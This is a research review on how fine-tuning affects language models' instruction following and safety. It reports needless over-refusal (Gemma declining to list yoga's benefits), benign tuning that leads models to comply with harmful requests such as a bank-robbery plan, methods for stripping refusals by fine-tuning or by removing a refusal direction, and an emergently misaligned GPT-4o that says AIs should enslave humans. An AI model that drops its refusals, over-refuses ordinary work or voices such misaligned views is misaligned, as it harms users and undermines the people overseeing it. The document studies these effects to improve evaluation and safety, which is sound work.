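Scores on IFBench have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Models rank differently on IFBench than on general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, reported scores of 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models, although one of them was near the top of a broad index of capabilities.

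General benchmarks can't replace a test of instruction following. In the experiments in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting the best training examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave better scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The constraints in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole answer, according to *LIFT* (2026), so these tests miss cases where a user wants a rule to apply to only one section.

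### Why longer answers tend to win

Scoring answers to open-ended requests usually requires a judge model instead of a checking program. AlpacaEval's judges compare answers to 805 instructions, and they have tended to favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested a version of GPT-4 against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

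They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's decisions:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × tanh(ΔL/s)))

Here a combines the difference between the two models with the difficulty of the instruction, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and b is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function makes each extra word matter less as the gap grows. If a is −0.2, b is 0.8 and the tuned model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the tuned model has a 60% chance of winning. At equal length (ΔL = 0), its chance is 45%, so it would probably lose.

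With this correction, the range for GPT-4 narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between the resulting ranking of models and people's votes on a public comparison site also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the formula needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. If tuning makes nearly every answer long, the correction may be inaccurate when it is most needed.

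Recent studies differ on how much length still affects LLM judges' decisions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judge models it tested. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. Some of those longer summaries may have won because they were better.

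Whether an LLM judge favours longer answers depends on the judge and the type of extra text. The judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tended to reward authoritative-sounding additions with no content, but marked down obvious padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge and two others preferred expanded answers, a Claude judge preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Evaluators need to test their own judge for length bias and report how much tuning changed answer length.

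### Harmful requests and needless refusals

Safety tests usually start with a list of requests that a model should not fulfil. SORRY-Bench has 440, ten for each of 44 categories of risk, ranging from threats to unqualified medical advice. The BeaverTails evaluation set has 700 in 14 categories, and HarmBench is another widely used collection. The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share of these requests that the model fulfils.

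A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on lists of harmful requests. XSTest therefore includes 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe requests. A question about how to kill a computer process, for example, sounds violent but is harmless. A tuned model that refuses more of both kinds may only be refusing more often, without being better at telling them apart.

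Evaluators then label the answers, usually with a judge model because there are hundreds of prompts and many versions of a model to test. They can either fine-tune a small model as the judge or write instructions for a general one. The instructions affect which answers count as harmful. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge for HarmBench and BeaverTails to label an answer harmful if it gives usable help, and not harmful if it refuses, redirects the user or stays too vague. A stricter evaluator might count a vague but willing answer as a failure.

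Researchers check a judge model against people, often using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much a judge agrees with people beyond what chance would produce. If people label 90% of answers safe and a judge labels every answer safe, the two agree 90% of the time, but kappa is zero. SORRY-Bench's judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model, had a kappa of 0.81. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.86.

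A safety judge with a good average score can still have serious weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese questions and answers. One, PolyGuard, seemed good at catching unsafe answers to three kinds of manipulative prompt, but it also labelled at least 98.7% of the safe answers unsafe. All seven missed most of the unsafe answers written as acrostics.

Safety ratings also depend on what counts as "safe". An answer may refuse without explaining why, or help the user without doing harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore had six judge models rate refusal, safety, helpfulness and three other qualities separately. It found that the judges' disagreements varied with the criterion and the type of harm.

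### The National Research Council study

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who work at Canada's National Research Council, tested how far these choices affect conclusions about fine-tuning. They started from four aligned chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They tuned each model separately on five benign datasets:

- Alpaca, a set of general instructions with open-ended answers
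- GSM8K, with worked answers to school maths problems
- Science10k, with reasoning followed by a multiple-choice answer
- ARC, school science questions answered with a single letter
- BoolQ, questions about a passage answered "True" or "False"

For each combination, they tried four LoRA settings: rank 16 or 64, applied to either the query and value matrices or every matrix in the layers. They saved the model after each of five epochs (passes through the data), which gave 4 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 400 tuned versions. They measured accuracy on the four datasets with checkable answers, and used the older model GPT-2 to compute perplexity.

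The 1,840 safety prompts were the 440 in SORRY-Bench, the 700 in BeaverTails, another 500 from a larger BeaverTails collection, and the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest. GPT-4o picked out the harmful prompts in the larger collection, and its labels agreed with a manual check 78% of the time, so a few of the 500 may not have been clearly harmful.

The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label answers harmful or harmless, and SORRY-Bench's judge to label whether they complied with the request. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, using the LoRA version with the best accuracy on each task.

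| Model | Before tuning | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, but the effect on harmfulness varied. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the change in Qwen3 8B after maths training, which amounts to about four answers in 1,840. The two highest figures, both for Qwen models tuned on ARC, were largely the result of a measurement error.

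#### When a single letter counts as unsafe

Every answer in ARC's training data is one letter. Models tuned on it often answered safety questions with a single character too, and models tuned on BoolQ had a similar problem. When asked for help destroying evidence of a murder, one BoolQ model replied only "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified broken answers as unsafe when they showed only a lack of capability, probably because such answers were unlike its training data. Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model generally rose with perplexity. The kappa scores for judge models do little to rule out this error, because a judge's ratings can match people's on fluent answers and still be wrong on broken ones.

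Even a one-word answer such as "True" could endorse a hateful claim if the prompt asks whether the claim is correct. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score, and suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format the model was tuned to use. A model that answers with letters would then be tested on harmful multiple-choice questions, which can draw answers from models that refuse harmful open-ended requests.

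A model's measured safety can depend on how incoherent answers are counted. Suppose an insurer tunes a chat model to sort claims into categories labelled A to D, then tests it on 200 harmful requests. The original model gave 20 harmful answers and 180 safe ones, a harmful rate of 10%. The tuned model gives 12 harmful answers, 88 safe ones and 100 stray letters. Its harmful rate is 6% if the stray letters count as safe, but 12% if they are excluded.

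| How the insurer counts the letters | Calculation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | (12 + 100) / 200 | 56% |
| As safe | 12 / 200 | 6% |
| Not at all | 12 / 100 | 12% |

Depending on how they are scored, the same answers can show a severe decline, a slight decline or an improvement. A judge that labels only some of the letters unsafe, as Llama Guard did, would give a figure between 6% and 56%.

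The 6% figure best measures how often the model gives harmful help, since the stray letters help nobody, but it does not show that the model still refuses requests as it did before tuning. Leaving the letters out means comparing the models on different sets of requests, though it seems fairer. Suppose 15 of the original model's 20 harmful answers were to the same 100 requests that the tuned model answered coherently. On those requests, the rate fell from 15% to 12%, so the apparent slight decline in safety becomes a slight improvement. The insurer should report all three counts, and fix the model before relying on any of them.

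#### Harm that rises early and falls later

Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before tuning, Qwen3 4B was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average. The final versions also tended to be the most accurate, so a customiser would most likely use them. An evaluator who tested after one epoch could find a problem that further training would have reduced.

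The researchers don't know why harmfulness fell. They didn't test the models on XSTest's safe requests, so they can't rule out that some models were refusing more requests of every kind. Their earlier results differed. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness kept rising or stayed high over five epochs. They tuned on Alpaca and one other set of general instructions, at a lower learning rate, and used SORRY-Bench's judge, which measures compliance, instead of Llama Guard.

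#### Refusal and harmfulness are different measures

That difference between judges could explain part of the conflict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to the models they had tuned on Alpaca, whose open-ended format made single-letter answers unlikely. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some answers fulfilled the request without being harmful. The two measures agreed less closely for smaller models. For the smallest Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose overall.

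Fraser and colleagues had found a similar split when they scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. In a tuned Mistral model, average and maximum toxicity both rose. A tuned Llama complied with more of the benchmark's requests than before, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. The two measures can differ because mild and vicious insults count equally towards a compliance rate.

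The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on the 500 extra BeaverTails prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge for both. This is a particular problem for research on preserving safety, including the study's own test of a safety-preserving variant of LoRA, because a method may seem to work on one set of prompts and fail on another.

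All this evidence comes from fairly small models, English prompts and LoRA, and the study reports variation across LoRA settings, not across random seeds. It still shows that a single safety score for a tuned model means little without the answers it was computed from.

### Fine-tuning as a test of worst-case capability

A low harmfulness score after ordinary customisation is also weak evidence about what the model could do after other training. If H(t) is the harm that a model can do after training run t, and a developer tests k runs, then

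max(H(t₁), …, H(t_k)) ≤ max H(t) over all possible runs

If a developer tunes ten versions of a model on maths and office documents and finds at most 5% harmful answers in any of them, someone who deliberately trains the model to be harmful may still get a much higher rate. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) similarly argues that the worst behaviour testers find with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

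The percentage of harmful answers measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do. A model that refuses to answer may have extensive knowledge of the subject or none. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them to stop refusing.

OpenAI tried to estimate this worst case before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Removing the refusals did little damage to its other abilities. On one written biology test, the release model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline.

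Across OpenAI's internal tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. The gpt-oss results are still a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve, since someone may find a better training method later. Wallace and colleagues write that the test results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

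METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. One recommendation was to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. METR also wanted clear criteria for the "High" threshold, but OpenAI didn't publish them. Outsiders can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores but can't check how close it came to the threshold.

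Thinking Machines Lab later ran a similar test on Inkling and a smaller version. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, variants trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models did. The company describes training only to remove refusals, not to increase dangerous skills, so its test seems less demanding than OpenAI's. Both developers relied partly on comparisons with models already available. Under that standard, each release in a series could add a small amount of risk and still pass.

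Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests after modification, and that no standard procedure exists for such tests. The results can depend heavily on the learning rate and the training data, and there are ways to modify a model other than fine-tuning. A developer who tries one weak method could wrongly conclude that the model is hard to misuse.

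The same caution applies when a developer has removed dangerous material from the pretraining data. Britain's AI Security Institute tested such filtering on models that work with proteins, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that the filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Developers of closed models can give testers a version without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one such version and of others with some or all safeguards in place. In one test, an early version of the model rarely refused requests when separate biological filters were turned off, although every version with full safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused all of them even without the filters. Testing only the finished product would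 have missed the weakness in the model itself.

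## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's refusals?

A customiser can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show this, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned two chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on two widely used instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They also tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which involves images as well as text. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

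To measure the effect, they gathered 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that got the worst grade, before and after tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
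| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because the researchers used a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) with each dataset. In every case, the models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. Deliberately harmful training data removed most of both models' refusals, far more than any of these benign datasets did.

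### Four possible explanations

Nothing in Alpaca suggests that fraud is acceptable, so the cause must be indirect. Qi and colleagues proposed two explanations but didn't test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training only on helpful answers might upset the balance between helpfulness and caution. Later research on how refusals work suggests two more.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
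|---|---|
| The model forgets which requests are harmful | Its internal states no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Refusal training mainly fixed the first few words of an answer | Damage comes early in training, from answers that open in a way the model didn't expect |
| Training weakens an internal signal for refusal | The signal fades as refusals weaken, even if the model still recognises harm |
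| The model learns to comply with any instruction | Varied instructions do more damage than a single narrow task |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Forgetting matters most for repair, because a model that can no longer recognise harmful requests has to relearn how to tell them from harmless ones, unlike a model that still recognises them but answers anyway.

Another proposal, reported in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that aligned models occupy a "safe basin" of weights, which later training can push them out of. This idea describes the damage more than it explains it. Other researchers have linked the damage to how closely the new data resemble the data used for the original safety training.

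### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with similar phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow "I cannot".

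A developer can therefore get a good safety score by changing little more than how answers begin, and this seems to be roughly what happened. When the researchers compared the chat and base versions' predictions for harmful answers, they differed most on the first few tokens and much less on later ones. If a harmful answer doesn't begin with a refusal, there is little in the later predictions to stop the model from continuing it.

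Harmless data can disturb these openings. Instruction tuning had made Llama-2-7B-Chat very likely to start its answers to harmless requests with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many task datasets go straight to the answer. Suppose a training answer starts with the token "SELECT", the start of a database query, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. Training pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest probability, so the push on "SELECT" is about five times that on a later token with a probability of 0.8. The first updates therefore mostly change how answers begin, and they do so by altering weights that also produce the openings of refusals.

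Qi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but the timing fits it well. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, and on SQL Create Context, a set of database queries. Before tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests.

| Training data | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Database queries | 13.6% | 14.9% |

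Between 86% and 90% of the rise came in the first ten steps. In another set of runs, the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over those ten steps, a common practice called warm-up. With warm-up, the model trained on summaries finished at 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were just as good. The model trained on queries finished at 3.3% instead of 15.4%. These results are strong evidence that the first few updates caused most of the rise, though they don't prove that the unexpected openings were the reason.

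The explanation also implies that refusals which extend further into an answer should survive better. The researchers gave one copy of the model extra training to extend its refusals in this way before tuning it on the summaries, and it finished at 2.1% without any warm-up. Some of the benefit may have come from more safety training, since the comparison model had none of this extra training. Shallow refusals aren't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer.

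### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal signal that makes a model refuse. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they recorded the residual stream h at the template tokens that follow a request, and calculated

r = (average h over harmful requests) − (average h over harmless requests)

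They used 128 requests of each kind, calculated r at every layer and template token, and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing this one direction from a model's internal states stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

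These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, because they changed the signal and then observed the behaviour. If refusal depends so much on one direction, ordinary training could weaken refusals on many subjects by shifting the model's states along it, though Arditi and colleagues didn't test this.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to a lack of ability. Yet steering with any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

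### Do the models still recognise harmful requests?

A refusal rate can't show whether a model has lost the concept of a harmful request or still has it and complies anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two cases by examining the internal states of 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

They started with eight chat models from five families. The seven main ones were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 13B, and Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B. The eighth was a mixture-of-experts Qwen model. They tuned each model with LoRA on five benign datasets, using three seeds, which gave 120 versions. Each run used 1,600 examples over 200 steps. They also fully fine-tuned two models on three of the datasets, which gave another 18 versions.

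Three of the datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain varied instructions, though Code-Alpaca's are all programming requests. The other two each cover one task, maths problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. A judge model labelled the answers to 288 harmful requests, and a second judge agreed with nearly all of its labels. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

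#### How the frozen probes work

The researchers fitted probes to each original chat model at two places in the input. One was the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed the whole request. The other was the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Each probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, with weights chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The separation between the two groups is

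d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores within the groups

They then froze the probes and applied them to the tuned versions to test whether the information could still be read in the original way. A new probe fitted to each version could succeed even if training had completely rearranged the information.

Suppose the averages are 10 apart in the original model and the spread is 2. Then d′ is 5. If the averages are 6 apart in a tuned version and the spread is 3, d′ is 2, so the tuned version has kept 0.4 of the original separation. The table gives the median share kept.

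| What the researchers measured | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, template's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| The same, with a newly fitted probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, template's last token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the separation remained intact in every version, at 0.97 to 1.13 times the original, even in a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. This is good evidence against simple forgetting, at least of the kind a probe can measure.

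At the template's last token, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the request itself. It still almost always scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, so the distinction had shrunk but not disappeared. The newly fitted probe recovered part of the loss, so some of the information had moved and some had become harder to read.

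Harmful compliance tended to rise more in versions where the drift left less separation at the template's last token. The rank correlation between the rise and the remaining separation was −0.87 across all 138 versions, and ranged from −0.69 to −0.93 within single models.

Every fine-tuning run changes how answers begin, so some disturbance at this position is normal. The researchers tested whether this explained the result by using a probe to distinguish long requests from short ones, and found that this separation also shrank there. But the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank more than the length separation where refusal weakened, and less where refusal survived, so general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

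These findings also make the competing explanations easier to reconcile. At the template's last token, the direction that Arditi and colleagues define kept 0.43 of its separation where refusal weakened and 0.88 where it didn't. In the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues followed during training, most of the drift had occurred after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. One would expect this if early updates to the openings of answers also weakened the refusal signal.

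*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests it recognises as harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on deliberately harmful data displaced the directions associated with refusal, and argues that general forgetting is not enough to explain the weakened refusals.

#### The bank robbery request

One of the harmful requests was for instructions on robbing a bank. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered "I can't fulfill that request." After training on Alpaca, the model began a numbered plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, it still refused.

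To compare individual requests, the researchers put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the robbery request scored 1.02 in the original model and 1.01 after training on GSM8K. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, about halfway between the two averages, and the model complied with the request.

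A drop in the score doesn't always mean the model will comply, though. After the same Alpaca training, the score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, further than for the robbery request, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of the usual stock refusal. The score for a request for help with stealing personal information barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model refused it in the usual way.

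Across the versions with weakened refusal, the median score was 0.39 for requests the models complied with and 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the ones they complied with still scored 0.95. The original model's scores did not reliably predict which requests the weakened versions would comply with, so those requests weren't mainly borderline cases from the start.

#### What the probe doesn't prove

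A probe shows that a weighted sum can read some information from the model's state, but not that the model uses that information. In the researchers' own check, a probe could also read whether a request was long or short, and request length presumably has little to do with whether a model refuses. The state at the request's last token might likewise contain a readable sign of harm that plays no part in refusal.

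The probe may also detect something other than harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which could differ in style. Matching the requests for length did not change the result. But with requests from other collections, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. In versions with weakened refusal, the probes kept 0.84 of their separation at the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. The difference between the two positions therefore remained, although recognition of harm was not fully intact on those requests.

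Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The drift at the template's last token plausibly weakens refusal, because Arditi and colleagues directly changed refusals by changing a very similar signal. But they tested chat models that had not yet been customised. A direct test would be to restore the signal in a tuned model and check whether its refusals came back.

The researchers also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They tried one model that reasons before it answers, but tuning on varied instructions made it almost stop reasoning, so its answers before and after tuning were not comparable. The study therefore provides little evidence about how tuning affects refusals in reasoning models.

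### Which data do the most damage?

The type of training data made a large difference in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The table shows each model's harmful compliance before tuning and the range of results after it.

| Model | Before | Varied instructions | Single tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
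| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | not tested |

Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while training on Dolly did so in 18 and training on Code-Alpaca in 15. The only single-task runs that weakened refusal were the three that trained OLMo 2 on GSM8K. Refusal fell by 23 to 35 points in those runs, and the researchers don't explain why they differed from the other single-task runs.

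This mostly fits the idea that models learn to comply with any instruction. Every example in GSM8K also gets an answer, but the requests look alike, so a model can learn a habit that applies only to maths problems. Alpaca's examples have little in common except that the assistant always does as asked. However, training on summarisation and on writing database queries, which are also narrow tasks, weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Besides the variety of instructions, the form of the answers, the training settings and the starting model evidently matter too.

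#### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested the compliance explanation more directly. Training chat models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse also made them more likely to comply with harmful ones, although the training data contained no harmful answers. The effect was much smaller when a model could learn a narrow exception instead of becoming less inclined to refuse in general. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their experiments.

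This could easily happen in legitimate customisation. An insurer's fraud team might want a model to discuss how people fake injury claims, which a cautious chat model may decline to do. Training on a few hundred answers to such questions would remove some needless refusals, but it might also weaken refusals the insurer wanted to keep. Filtering the data for harmful content wouldn't prevent this, because the effect depends on how the original model would have responded to each request.

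#### LoRA, full fine-tuning and seeds

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in both models that Cao and colleagues used to compare them. In Llama 3.1 8B, every full fine-tuning run on Alpaca ended with at least 73.6% harmful compliance, while the highest LoRA result was 59.0%. This fits the finding that LoRA typically changes a model less. But the adapters covered only the attention matrices, and the two methods used different learning rates, so the result doesn't show that LoRA would be safer if both methods had learned the new task equally well.

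The random seed used in training also had a surprisingly large effect. For each model and dataset, the study compared three LoRA seeds. The gap between the highest and lowest rates of harmful compliance had a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26. Qwen3 14B, trained on Code-Alpaca, complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending only on the seed. In full fine-tuning, the gap reached 31 points for Llama trained on Dolly. In four of the 40 LoRA combinations, some seeds met the study's threshold for weakened refusal and others didn't. If a customiser tests one model and then retrains with a different seed before deployment, the deployed model is untested.

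### The same problem in audio models

Benign training can weaken refusals of spoken requests too. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tuned three models that accept speech (Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni). Before tuning, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the requests in one spoken test. Tuning on benign recordings whose words most resembled harmful requests raised the rate to as much as 87%. Randomly chosen benign recordings usually did less damage but still raised the rate in most cases.

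These models use a separate network, called an encoder, to turn sound into vectors for the language model. The researchers kept the encoder frozen, so tuning couldn't have changed how it represented sound. They found that the language model still detected harmful content but stopped refusing. Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that the language model will still detect harmful content, because tuning can change how the language model's layers process the encoder's output.

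Roh and colleagues contrast this with text models, where they say fine-tuning overwrites both harm detection and refusal. Cao and colleagues' results contradict that claim for benign fine-tuning. In both kinds of model, harm detection seems to survive better than refusal.

### Why some studies find little or no damage

Models often keep refusing harmful requests after benign tuning, and sometimes their rate of harmful answers falls. After training on GSM8K or MedQA, Gemma 3 12B's harmful compliance fell from 7.3% to between 1.7% and 5.9%. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 4.62% to 2.88% after training on a random half of one benign dataset, but rose to 32.69% after training on a random three-quarters of it. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training on dialogue summaries raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma 1.1 7B, but from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

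The researchers trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the last comparison doesn't show that Gemma's refusals were harder to weaken. Their warm-up results show how much the size of the early training steps matters. Studies that use the same dataset can therefore disagree because one used smaller early steps.

The effect may also depend on when the model first learned about safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models that learned about it during pretraining with models that learned about it only during instruction tuning. All of them gave few harmful answers at first. After tuning on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled in the models without safety pretraining but rose only slightly in those with it. People who customise a commercial chat model rarely know which kind they have, and two models with the same safety score may respond very differently to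 the same training.

Some apparent improvements may only reflect how safety is measured, since needless refusals and garbled answers also lower harmful compliance. Very small changes also mean little. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance fell from 0.7% to 0.3% after maths training, a difference of one request out of 288.

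## When does narrow training change a model's conduct in general?

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful help to people who ask for it. More strangely, some fine-tuning makes a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered this in early 2025 in a version of GPT-4o they had trained to write insecure code. They called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct in a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Their article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

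### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file. The assistant answered each with code that an attacker could exploit, and nothing in the example mentioned the vulnerability. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the researchers found the wider effect by accident. When asked, the tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, and then its own alignment at 40. It refused to give a napalm recipe but gave alarming answers to harmless questions. Asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It also suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom.

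The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave any. The same training had a weaker effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none on GPT-4o mini unless the question asked for code. It also affected open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

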